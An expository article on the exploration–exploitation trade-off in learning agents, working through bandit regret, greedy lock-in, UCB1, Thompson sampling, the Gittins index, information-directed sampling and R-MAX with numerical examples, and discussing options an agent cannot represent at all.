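# Exploration and exploitation in learning agents, and the problem of representing what has not yet been discovered

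## Learning by acting when the best option is unknown

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The same theory applies whether the agent is a robot, a program that picks advertisements for a website, or a doctor treating a series of patients. In each round the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action turned out. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. Learning means using the evidence so far to change the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

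An agent that learns by acting sees the results only of the actions it takes. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the treatment she prescribed but not how the same patient would have done on a different one. This gives an agent two reasons to choose an action. Exploitation is choosing the action that looks best given what the agent knows, and exploration is choosing an action at least partly to learn from its result. A doctor who tries a promising new drug both to cure the patient and to learn about the drug is therefore still exploring.

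### Bandit problems and regret

The simplest version of this choice is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and its choices do not change the situation. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler in front of a machine with several levers, or arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. She can learn the rates only by pulling the levers. The tutorial's modern example is a website with several banner ads, where each ad is an arm and a click is a payout. Showing an ad gives the site information about the ad's click rate but does not change that rate.

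An agent can store what it has learned about each arm as one number, the average reward so far. It can also store a probability distribution over the arm's possible reward rates. The distribution before any evidence is called the prior, and the distribution updated on the evidence is called the posterior. Suppose an arm either gives a reward or doesn't, and the prior makes every reward rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $s$ rewards and $f$ failures, the posterior's average is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, and the posterior narrows around its average as the number of trials grows.

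The posterior shows how uncertain an arm's payout rate is, which the average does not. Russo and his co-authors imagine an agent with three arms. It has tried the first two a thousand times each, for 600 and 400 payouts, and the third five times, for 2 payouts. The second and third arms have the same average, 0.4, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third still has about an 18 per cent chance of being the best. An agent that compares only averages has no reason to try the third arm rather than the second, even though trying the second again would almost certainly be a waste of time.

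To compare ways of playing, theorists measure regret, the reward lost by not having played the best option from the start. In the notation of *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{j(t)}$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{j(t)}$ is the average reward of the option that the agent chose in round $t$. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the name to what the formula measures, the price of not knowing which arm is best.

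The regret formula uses the arms' true average payouts rather than the actual payouts, so an unlucky pull of the best arm adds nothing to regret. The agent cannot compute its own regret because it doesn't know the true averages, so regret is a tool for someone analysing the agent from outside. Regret also counts every round. As Foster and Rakhlin point out in the medical case, it reflects the treatment of all the patients along the way, whereas a different measure might depend only on whether the doctor ends up recommending the right drug.

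How fast regret grows matters most. If the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, shrinks toward zero, the agent eventually does about as well per round as if it had known the best option from the start. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent keeps losing the same average amount per round indefinitely. No rule that works across a range of problems avoids regret entirely, but good rules keep its growth slow.

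### How a greedy learner gets stuck

The obvious policy, called the greedy policy, is to try every option once and then always take the one with the best average so far. After the opening trials, it is pure exploitation.

Let option A pay 1 with probability 0.5 and option B pay 1 with probability 0.7; otherwise each pays nothing. B is better by 0.2 a round. The learner tries each once, and four things can happen:

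| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | pays | 0.35 | faces a tie, and the next results decide |
| pays | pays nothing | 0.15 | plays A for ever |
| pays nothing | pays | 0.35 | plays B for ever |
| pays nothing | pays nothing | 0.15 | stays for ever with whichever option pays first |

In the second row, A's average starts at 1 and B's at 0. A's average then drifts down toward 0.5 as the failures come in, but it can never reach 0 because A has already paid out once. B's average stays at 0 because the learner never plays B again. So with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the learner keeps playing the worse option and loses 0.2 a round on average. Its expected loss is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 a round, or about 300 over 10,000 rounds, out of the 7,000 that B would have paid on average.

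The estimate above is a lower bound because other rows of the table also lead to A. If both first tries fail and the learner breaks ties with a fair coin, A is the first to give a reward in 5 cases out of 12, which adds roughly 0.06 to the chance of lock-in. The figure of 300 is also an average over very different outcomes. A learner stuck on A loses about 2,000 over the 10,000 rounds, while one that happened to land on B at the start loses almost nothing.

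More rounds do not help the greedy learner. After ten thousand plays of A, its estimate of A is very accurate, but its estimate of B still rests on a single failure. Foster and Rakhlin analyze a close variant where one option always gives a reward of ½ and the other gives 1 with probability ¾, so the greedy learner gets stuck with probability ¼. They attribute this to partial feedback. If every round revealed the rewards of both options, B's average would exceed A's within a reasonable time and the greedy policy would work.

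The learner can get stuck even without a misleading result. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options that pay with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The learner begins by treating every payout rate as equally likely, so its estimate for each option starts at 0.5. If it tries the worst option first and gets two payouts in a row, it keeps choosing that option because its estimates for the others are still 0.5. With more evidence, its estimate for the worst option settles at the correct value of 0.7, but it never discovers that another option pays with probability 0.9.

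Lock-in is less general than the two-option example suggests. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that with many options the greedy policy can do well, in some models close to the best possible, because it gets exploration "free". Roughly, a learner with hundreds of options drops each one that gives poor rewards, and if good options are common it soon finds one that keeps giving good rewards. Lock-in is most harmful when options are few or good ones are rare.

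### Thompson's patients and Robbins's coins

The problem is older than machine learning. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) defended using "data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when the action cannot wait for more. To allocate patients between two treatments, he proposed computing the posterior probability that a treatment is the better one and giving it to the next patient with that probability. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), quote his motive, which was to spare people "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". In the example above, a greedy learner would never return to B after A has paid once and B has failed once. By Thompson's formula, B still has a 1/6 probability of being better, so his rule plays it next with that probability.

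Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. He first considered keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. In the long run, this rule earns at most about 17 cents a toss less than always tossing the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents a toss on average. On options A and B, the switching rule would earn 0.625 a round, still short of 0.7. He then gave a rule whose average loss per toss approaches zero for any two coins. It is greedy except at fixed, increasingly rare times, when it tosses each coin regardless of its record, so a run of bad luck cannot rule out a coin permanently. Robbins used neither the word "bandit" nor the word "regret", and he did not cite Thompson. Later surveys differ on the problem's origin. *Algorithms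 for multi-armed bandit problems* credits Robbins with introducing it, while Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, date its study to the 1930s.

### When actions change the situation

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit problem, an action can change the situation the agent faces next. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state.

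A driver's commute to work can be modeled as an MDP. Each junction is a state, each road out of it is an action, and the minutes she spends on that road are a negative reward. A slow road may be worth taking because it leads to a fast one, so she has to judge an action partly by the state it takes her to. She could instead treat each route as one arm of a bandit, but, as Russo and colleagues note, the number of routes generally grows exponentially with the number of road segments, which makes trying them all impractical.

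Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model assigns a probability to every possible token, which makes it a policy over text. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict a large body of existing writing. Reinforcement learning after pretraining has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Only the answers the model writes get a score, so its trainers, like the doctor, don't see how the alternatives would have done.

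### Three kinds of ignorance

The discussion so far assumes that the agent has the right list of options. Whether it does depends on its representation, meaning the states, actions, features and hypotheses it can use to describe its situation. An agent can be ignorant in three ways, each needing a different remedy.

An agent may have an option on its list whose value is still unknown. For example, a diner may never have ordered the fish, or an advertising program may have shown one of its ten banners only five times. The agent can learn more about the option's value by trying it.

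An agent may also be able to describe a situation it has never been in. A driver may see a junction on her map that she has never visited, across the river, and a warehouse robot may have a floor plan showing an aisle it has not yet entered. The agent can include such a place in a plan, but a single trial is not enough to learn about it, because the agent must first get there, perhaps through a series of actions that bring no reward.

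An agent's representation may also lack an option entirely. Suppose a railway station opened near the driver's house last month and she has not heard of it. She has never considered the train, so she can neither give it a value nor plan to take it. Economists and philosophers call this condition unawareness, and it differs from believing that the train is slow or unlikely to be running. Similarly, the best banner for the advertising program might be an eleventh that nobody has drawn. However much the program explores, at random or by Thompson's rule, it can only show one of the existing ten.

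Regret does not include this loss, because $\mu^*$ in the formula is the average reward of the best option *on the list*. An advertising program can therefore drive its regret per round to zero, and so meet the usual standard for good exploration, while the site earns half of what the undrawn banner would have brought in.

A useful test for telling an unvisited situation from a missing one is whether the agent could represent it in its own terms. The warehouse robot's floor plan has a square for the aisle it hasn't entered, so that aisle is only unvisited. If the plan is flat, it can't represent the top of a shelf, so the shelf top is missing even though the robot passes that shelf every day. Language models are a harder case. A model can in principle produce any string of tokens, so no answer is missing at that level, but it may give a correct proof so little probability that it would not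 write it in a million attempts.

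## Regret and the rules for choosing among listed options

When the best option is on the list, an agent can find it, but it has to try worse ones in some rounds. Theorists have worked out roughly the minimum number of rounds this takes, and several rules come close to it.

### The least that learning can cost

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins (who had posed the two-coin problem in 1952) proved a lower limit on regret. It covers every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem in some family. The limit needs a condition of this kind, because the rule "always play B" has no regret at all on problems where B is best. *Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms*, an online summary of results, writes the limit as

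$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i\,\|\,\mu^*)}$$

where $R_T$ is the expected regret and $\Delta_i = \mu^*-\mu_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly plays of option $i$ build up evidence that it does not pay as well as the best. For options that either pay 1 or pay nothing, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it equals $p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$.

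For option A, which pays with probability 0.5, and option B, which pays with probability 0.7, the divergence is about 0.087. Dividing the gap of 0.2 by 0.087 gives about 2.3, so regret must eventually grow at least as fast as $2.3\ln T$. At 10,000 rounds, $2.3\ln T$ is about 21, while the greedy learner's expected loss is at least 300.

The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on A too soon. A's average reward may be slightly above 0.7, and its results so far may just be bad luck. If so, dropping A loses reward in every later round, so the agent must keep the probability of this mistake down to about $1/T$. That takes about $\ln T$ units of evidence (measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio), and each play of A supplies 0.087 units on average. The agent therefore has to play A about $\ln T/0.087$ times, or about 106 times in 10,000 rounds, and each play loses 0.2 in expected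 reward.

The figure of 21 is the leading term of a long-run formula, and actual regret at 10,000 rounds can be lower. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that regret grows almost in proportion to $T$ at first, while the agent cannot yet tell the options apart, and only later slows to logarithmic growth. They simulated Thompson's rule on six options that paid between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time, and its regret stayed below the Lai–Robbins curve unless $T$ was extremely large. They add that many applications may never reach the logarithmic phase.

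The Lai–Robbins limit describes regret on a fixed problem as $T$ grows. Another measure fixes $T$ and takes a rule's regret on its worst problem, which is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ with $K$ options. In the hard problems, every option pays half the time except one, which pays slightly more often. An agent needs around $1/\Delta^2$ plays to detect a gap of $\Delta$, for a total regret of about $1/\Delta$. If it never detects the gap, its regret is at most $\Delta T$. The worst gap is near $1/\sqrt{T}$, where both amounts are about $\sqrt{T}$, because wider gaps are easier to detect and smaller ones add little regret even if missed. Over 10,000 rounds, that means a gap of about 0.01 and a regret of order 100.

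### Exploring on a schedule

The simplest way to prevent greedy lock-in is to force some exploration. The epsilon-greedy rule picks an option at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays the option with the best average so far. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and options A and B, the agent plays A at random in 5 per cent of rounds for as long as it runs. These plays add 0.01 to its regret per round on average, which comes to 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over 100,000. The agent never gets stuck on A, but its regret still grows linearly because it keeps exploring at the same rate long after it has learned that B is better.

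If $\varepsilon$ shrinks over time like $c/t$, the number of random plays grows only logarithmically, and so can the regret. But if $c$ is too small, the agent stops exploring before it can tell the options apart, and how large $c$ must be depends on the gap, which the agent doesn't know. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) gives a schedule that doesn't depend on the gap, $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/3}$, with a worst-case regret of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. To do better, the agent has to adapt its exploration to the results.

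Crude rules still often do well in practice. A steady loss of 0.01 a round adds up to little if the agent will play only a few hundred rounds. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, compared the popular rules experimentally and found that simple heuristics such as epsilon-greedy beat the theoretically sound ones by a significant margin in most settings. They also found that most rules' performance varied dramatically with the details of the problem.

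Explore-then-commit tries every option a set number of times, then plays the one with the best results in every remaining round. Companies do this when they run an A/B test, showing two versions of a website to equal numbers of visitors and then keeping the more profitable one. Suppose the agent has 10,000 rounds with A and B. By a normal approximation, a trial of 20 plays each adds only 4 to the regret but picks the wrong option about 9 per cent of the time, so the total expected regret is about 190. A trial of 100 plays each adds 20 but almost always picks B, so the total is about 23. If the gap were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same 100-play trial would pick the worse option 39 per cent of the time, and a trial of more than 1,000 plays each would be better.

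An agent that doesn't know the gap has to choose $N$, the number of times it tries each option, without it. After those trials, its averages are off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the option it commits to may be worse than the best by about that much in every remaining round. Its regret is then around $N + T/\sqrt{N}$. Setting $N = T^{2/3}$ balances the two terms and gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, the rate that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports for an unknown gap.

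Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, calculated how much regret the commitment itself adds when there are two options whose rewards follow normal distributions with variance 1. Multiplying each number below by $\ln T/\Delta$ gives the lowest long-run regret that each kind of rule can achieve.

| | Trial of fixed length, then commit | Trial that stops when the evidence is clear, then commit | No commitment |
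|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | ½ |
| Gap unknown | no logarithmic rate | 4 | 2 |

Committing to one option after a trial doubles the regret compared with continuing to choose freely, even with the best stopping rule. When the gap is unknown, the difference comes from how the plays are divided. A trial divides them equally, so both averages are uncertain when the agent compares them. An agent that keeps choosing freely plays the better option most of the time, so it measures that option's average very accurately while adding almost no regret. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the worse option, and the agent needs half as many plays of it to be equally sure.

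Some rules lie between a single trial and free choice. Successive elimination runs a series of trials. After each trial, it drops the options that are clearly doing badly and gives the rest four times as many plays in the next. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) describes a rule that commits provisionally to the apparent winner, measures it more accurately during that period, and then tests the rejected options against the improved measurement before committing for good.

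### Optimism: UCB1

An optimistic agent treats each option as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. The highest plausible average is the option's upper confidence bound, or UCB, an idea that *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) traces to Lai and Robbins's 1985 paper. The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The agent plays every option once. After that, it computes an index for each option $i$ in every round and plays the option with the highest index:

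$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has played it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The square root is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as the agent plays the option and rises slowly while the agent plays others, so the agent eventually returns to every option. Cesa-Bianchi explains in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that the bonus is the width of a confidence interval that contains the option's true average with probability $1-1/t$.

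Suppose A has succeeded in 50 of 100 plays and B in 4 of 10. After these 110 rounds, A's index is $0.5+\sqrt{2\ln 110/100}\approx 0.81$ and B's is $0.4+\sqrt{2\ln 110/10}\approx 1.37$. UCB1 therefore plays B, even though B has the lower average. (An index can exceed 1, the highest possible average, because the formula does not cap it.) If B then failed every time, UCB1 would play it 14 times in a row before going back to A.

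UCB1 works because the bonus can favor a worse option only a limited number of times. In the example where A and B have true mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, both observed averages are usually within one bonus of the truth. When they are, B's index is at least 0.7, and A's index is at most 0.5 plus two bonuses, one for a lucky average and one that the formula adds. UCB1 can play A only if A's index is at least as high as B's, so A's bonus must be at least 0.1. Once the agent has played A more than $200\ln T$ times, the bonus is smaller than that and UCB1 stops playing A. Over 10,000 rounds, this allows about 1,840 plays of A and a regret of about 370.

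This upper bound grows logarithmically, like the Lai–Robbins limit, but is about 17 times as high. Part of the difference comes from UCB1's bonus, which does not depend on the shape of the reward distributions. *bandit theory part i* (2016), a set of lecture notes, reports that a slightly different derivation of the confidence bound reduces the constant to that of Lai and Robbins. Foster and Rakhlin show that optimism also does well in the worst case, attaining the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate, although the usual proof for the plain version of the rule gives a bound that is larger by a logarithmic factor.

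### Posterior sampling

Thompson's rule is to play each option with the probability that it is the best. An agent can follow this rule without computing those probabilities. In each round, it draws one payout rate at random from each option's posterior, plays the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's posterior on the result. This procedure is now called Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling.

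In the example where A has paid out 50 times in 100 plays and B has paid out 4 times in 10, suppose the priors make every rate equally likely. A's posterior then has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and B's has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.14. B's posterior is wide enough that its draw is higher than A's about 28 per cent of the time, so Thompson sampling plays B next with that probability, whereas UCB1 is certain to play it. After 14 further failures by B, when UCB1 would only just be returning to A, Thompson sampling would choose B well under 1 per cent of the time.

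Thompson sampling explores without an explicit bonus. An option the agent has rarely tried has a wide posterior, which sometimes produces a high draw. As results come in, the posterior narrows and these chance high draws stop. *Exploration and Persuasion* reports that Thompson sampling achieves logarithmic regret with the best possible constant on ordinary bandit problems. Its weak point is the prior. An agent that starts out nearly certain that option B is bad will rarely draw a high rate for B, so it will be slow to collect the results that would correct that belief.

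### What information is worth

UCB1 and Thompson sampling respond to uncertainty, but neither calculates how much a result would be worth. An agent could in principle calculate this exactly by considering every action, every result that might follow and every later choice it might make in response, and then take the action with the highest expected total reward. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, note that computing or even storing such a plan is generally infeasible.

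In the 1970s the British statistician John Gittins found an important exception. He considered an agent that discounts the future, so that a reward $k$ rounds from now counts $\gamma^k$ as much as one today, for some $\gamma$ below 1. An option's Gittins index is the fixed reward per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and playing the option now, with the right to switch to the fixed reward at any later round.

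Consider a machine that either pays 1 every time or never pays, with even odds, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The first play shows which kind of machine it is. If it pays, the agent keeps playing it. If it doesn't, the agent has lost one round and takes the payment $\lambda$ from then on. On a scale where receiving 1 every round forever is worth 1, trying the machine is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0.9\lambda$. This equals $\lambda$ when $\lambda\approx 0.91$, which is the machine's index. The machine's expected payout is only 0.5, so the other 0.41 is the value of what the agent learns from the first play. With $\gamma = 0.5$, later rounds count for less, so that knowledge is worth less and the index drops to 0.67.

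Gittins proved that the agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always playing the option with the highest index. This reduces a problem with many options to a separate calculation for each one. The result requires that playing one option reveals nothing about the others, and that options don't change while the agent isn't playing them.

An agent that follows the Gittins index can also settle permanently on the worse option. If a second machine is certain to pay 0.95 a round, the agent never tries the uncertain one, whose index is 0.91, even though it has an even chance of paying 1 every round. This is the right choice given how heavily the agent discounts the future, but its undiscounted regret grows by an average of 0.025 a round forever.

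### Actions that pay badly but teach a lot

Optimism and Thompson sampling play only options that might be the best. Russo and Van Roy test this approach on a problem where one action reveals which other action is best. Exactly one of $K$ ordinary actions pays 1, and the others pay nothing. An additional action, number 0, pays $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good action. This is never more than ½, so the agent knows from the start that action 0 isn't the best.

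With $K=100$, an agent that uses UCB or Thompson sampling tries the ordinary actions one at a time and fails about 50 times on average before it finds the good one. It could instead play action 0 once and learn from the reward which action is good. A reward of 0.01, for example, means that the good action is number 50. Playing action 0 sacrifices less than one unit of reward, however large $K$ is. A doctor faces a similar choice with a diagnostic test, which cures nobody but may show which of a dozen treatments will work.

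Russo and Van Roy's own rule, information-directed sampling, is designed to find such actions. In each round it chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of playing each action so as to minimise

$$\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta_t(\pi)$ is the regret that the agent expects in this round and $g_t(\pi)$ is its expected information gain, meaning the expected fall in its uncertainty (measured by entropy) about which action is best. In the problem with 100 ordinary actions, action 0 has an expected regret of 0.97 and an information gain of 4.6, for a ratio of about 0.2. An ordinary action has an expected regret of 0.99 and an information gain of only 0.056, for a ratio of about 17.5. The rule therefore plays action 0 first.

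The quantity $g_t$ counts only information about which action is best, and this restriction matters. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. Showing everything is always best, because the customer can then pick her favourite. A rule that rewarded all information about her tastes could lead the shop to hide her favourites to find out how she ranks the rest.

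A rule can also fail by looking only at the next decision. The knowledge-gradient rule values a play by how much it is expected to improve the agent's next choice. Suppose one option is known to pay half the time, and another has a 20 per cent chance of paying with probability ¾ and otherwise pays with probability ¼. After one payout, the second option's expected rate is only 0.46, so a single play can never change which option looks better. The rule therefore values that play at zero and never makes it, even though two payouts in a row would put the second option ahead. Over 10,000 rounds, the rule's expected regret is 500.

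Information-directed sampling also beat UCB and Thompson sampling in Russo and Van Roy's simulations of standard problems, where those rules were already known to do well. But with a very large number of actions, calculating the information gain and minimising the ratio can be computationally difficult.

Russo and Van Roy concede that the revealing action is somewhat contrived, but Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism*, found the same weakness in linear bandits, where each option's average is a weighted sum of shared unknown quantities. Their example has only three options and two unknown quantities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. On average, the first option pays $\theta_1$, the second pays $\theta_2$, and the third pays $0.999\,\theta_1+0.002\,\theta_2$. The true values are $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, so the options pay 1, 0 and 0.999 on average.

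The third option would be the best if $\theta_2$ were more than half of $\theta_1$. The agent can rule this out by comparing the first and third options, but their expected rewards differ by only 0.001, so the comparison takes an enormous number of plays. By Lattimore and Szepesvári's formula, the total regret is about $2{,}000\ln T$. Each play of the second option adds a full unit of regret but measures $\theta_2$ directly, and about $8\ln T$ plays are enough. Removing this bad option from the list would make the regret about 250 times as large.

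An optimistic agent stops playing the second option once that option is clearly not the best, which can be well before the agent has measured $\theta_2$ accurately enough to rule out the third. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the weights can be chosen so that the long-run regret of any algorithm of the usual optimistic kind exceeds the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. They argue that Thompson sampling fails for the same reason.

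These results do not undermine optimism in ordinary bandit problems, where playing an option gives information only about that option, so there is nothing useful to learn from playing one that is certainly not the best. The problem arises when options share unknown quantities, and even then Lattimore and Szepesvári grant that both approaches are close to optimal in the worst case. Their own strategy reaches the long-run optimum, but they call it "extraordinarily naive" and do not show that it performs well over a realistic number of rounds.

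### Finding the best option is a different goal

When only the final recommendation matters, as it may in a drug trial, the agent faces a different problem, called best-arm identification. In one version, the agent must name the best option with a probability of error below some $\delta$, using as few plays as possible. In the other, it has a fixed number of plays and tries to minimize its probability of error.

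An agent with this goal should play A much more often than one that minimises regret. Over 10,000 rounds with A and B, an agent near the Lai–Robbins limit plays A about 106 times, so its estimate of A's rate has a standard error of about 0.05. Playing each option 5,000 times reduces the standard error to 0.007 and makes a wrong recommendation almost impossible, but raises the regret from about 21 to 1,000. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that good rules for regret, including UCB1, also do well at predicting the best option. The difference between the two goals matters when the agent needs to be extremely sure.

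The number of plays needed for near certainty also explains one of the regrets in the table on commitment. For two options with normal rewards of variance 1, identifying the better one with error probability $\delta$ takes about $(8/\Delta^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ plays. An agent that will commit for the rest of $T$ rounds needs $\delta$ to be about $1/T$. Half the trial plays go to the worse option, and each adds $\Delta$ to the regret, which gives the $4\ln T/\Delta$ in the table.

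### What the guarantees assume

The logarithmic guarantees assume that the agent has a complete list of options, that it knows which family the reward distributions belong to, and that each option's average reward stays the same.

UCB1's bonus, for example, is correct for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose an option gives a reward of 10,000 once in a thousand plays and nothing otherwise. Its average is 10, but its first hundred plays will most likely yield nothing, and UCB1 would then rank it below B. Knowing more about the family can also reduce regret. The Lai–Robbins limit exists because A might be better than B. If the agent knew in advance that no option averages more than 0.7, B's record would eventually give it no reason to keep trying A. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz point out that the lower limit disappears in such a case, and that an agent that knows the best average can keep its total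 regret below a fixed amount however long it plays.

Adversarial bandits drop the assumptions that rewards come from a particular family of distributions and that those distributions stay fixed over time. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) allows rewards that follow no statistical law, including rewards chosen by an opponent. Regret now compares the agent's total reward with that of the best single option over all $T$ rounds. No predictable rule can guarantee low regret. With two options, an opponent who knows the rule can give a reward of 0 to the option the agent is about to choose and 1 to the other. The agent receives nothing, while the two options' rewards add up to $T$, so the better option totals at least $T/2$ and the agent's regret is at least $T/2$.

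The agent therefore has to randomise. The standard method gives each option a weight and plays the options with probabilities roughly in proportion to their weights. When an option yields a reward, the agent divides the reward by the probability it had of playing that option, and raises the option's weight by an amount that depends on the result. An option with a 10 per cent chance of being played gets ten times the credit when the agent plays it, so rarely played options get fair credit on average. Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* surveys bounds for such randomised rules that hold for any assignment of rewards and are tight to within logarithmic factors. The drawback is that the agent's regret grows at the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{KT}$, when it could have grown at $\ln T$ on an easy problem with stable rewards.

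Low adversarial regret can still mean a poor result if the best option changes. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 0 afterwards, and option B does the reverse. Either option alone gives a total of 5,000, so an agent that collects 5,000 has no regret, although switching from A to B after round 5,000 would have given 10,000. Researchers who study non-stationary bandits instead compare the agent with the best option in each round. The agent discards old results or gives them less weight so that its averages reflect recent rewards, and it keeps exploring because a neglected option may have improved. No rule can guarantee low regret on this measure if the rewards change arbitrarily, so the guarantees assume that the options' average rewards change rarely or by small amounts.

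All of these variants still give the agent a list of options, even those that allow infinitely many. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* mentions two models in which the list changes. In sleeping bandits, some options are unavailable in some rounds. In mortal bandits, options expire and new ones replace them. Versions of UCB1 work well in both, but the agent is always told which options it has.

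## Exploration when actions have delayed effects

Unlike an option in a bandit problem, an untried action in an MDP may be many steps away, and those steps may yield no reward or new information, so to explore, the agent has to plan a route to the parts of the environment it doesn't know.

An agent faces a chain of 20 states, each with a red and a blue button. The correct button moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the start, and the correct color varies from state to state. The only reward is 1, for pressing the correct button in state 20, after which the agent returns to the start. An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the reward with probability $1/2^{20}$ in each episode, or run from the start, so it needs about a million episodes on average to reach the reward once.

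An agent that remembers where each button led needs at most 21 episodes. In each episode it uses buttons it already knows to reach one it has never pressed, and it never repeats a press that sent it back. Every failed episode therefore rules out one of the 20 wrong buttons. For a chain of length $N$, the limit is $N+1$ episodes, compared with about $2^N$ for random play. If the buttons sometimes failed at random, the agent would have to press each one several times, but the number of episodes would still be polynomial in $N$.

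Exploring evenly within each state is not enough. Suppose the agent always presses whichever button it has pressed least often in its current state. Only half of its visits to each state lead to the next, so it still reaches the reward only about once in a million episodes. By then it has pressed each button in state 1 hundreds of thousands of times, but it can't tell from the rewards that one of them leads toward an untried button in state 15.

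### E3 and R-MAX

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), the first algorithm that provably learns to act almost optimally in any MDP within a polynomial number of steps. The agent treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it uses its model of the known states to compute two plans, one that earns as much reward as possible without leaving them and one that is as likely as possible to leave them. It follows the first plan if that plan is close to optimal for the whole MDP, and otherwise it follows the second.

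R-MAX needs only one plan. As Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe it, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a model in which every action in every state pays the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to an imaginary state that pays $R_{\max}$ forever.
2. It computes the policy that would earn the most over the next $T$ steps if the model were true, and follows it.
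3. Whenever it takes an action that is still unknown in that state, it records the reward and the next state.
4. After $K$ tries of an action in a state, it marks that state-action pair as known and replaces the imaginary result with the observed reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.
5. It computes a new policy from the updated model and continues.

On the chain, $K=1$ is enough because each button always does the same thing. If the agent presses red in state 1 and returns to the start, its model now assigns no reward to red but still assigns the maximum to blue, so the agent plans to press blue. Later, it may press 14 buttons that it knows give no reward, because they lead to an untried button in state 15. Planning carries that button's assumed value back to the choice in state 1.

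R-MAX works because, in each phase of $T$ steps, the agent either earns close to the optimal average reward or has a good chance of trying an unknown action. Let $p$ be the probability that it tries one during the phase. Apart from small estimation errors, the model is accurate on every path that avoids unknown actions, so it overstates the policy's average reward by at most $pR_{\max}$. The model's prediction is also at least the true optimum, because the model errs only by overestimating. The policy's actual average reward is therefore at least the optimum minus $pR_{\max}$. If $R_{\max}=1$ and the policy's average falls 0.02 short of the optimum, the agent had at least a 2 per cent chance of trying an unknown action. The number of state-action pairs is finite and each needs only $K$ tries, so the agent cannot keep falling short for long.

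R-MAX doesn't necessarily explore everything. Suppose state 1 had a third button that gave a reward of 0.9 every time, and $T=20$. The agent would stay and press that button, because doing so for 20 steps would earn 18, whereas walking 19 steps without reward to an untried button would earn at most 1. The guarantee compares R-MAX only with policies whose average reward comes close to its long-run level within $T$ steps. Kearns and Singh explain that some such limit is necessary because, if even the best policy needs many steps to reach a remote reward, no learner can match that policy's long-run average sooner.

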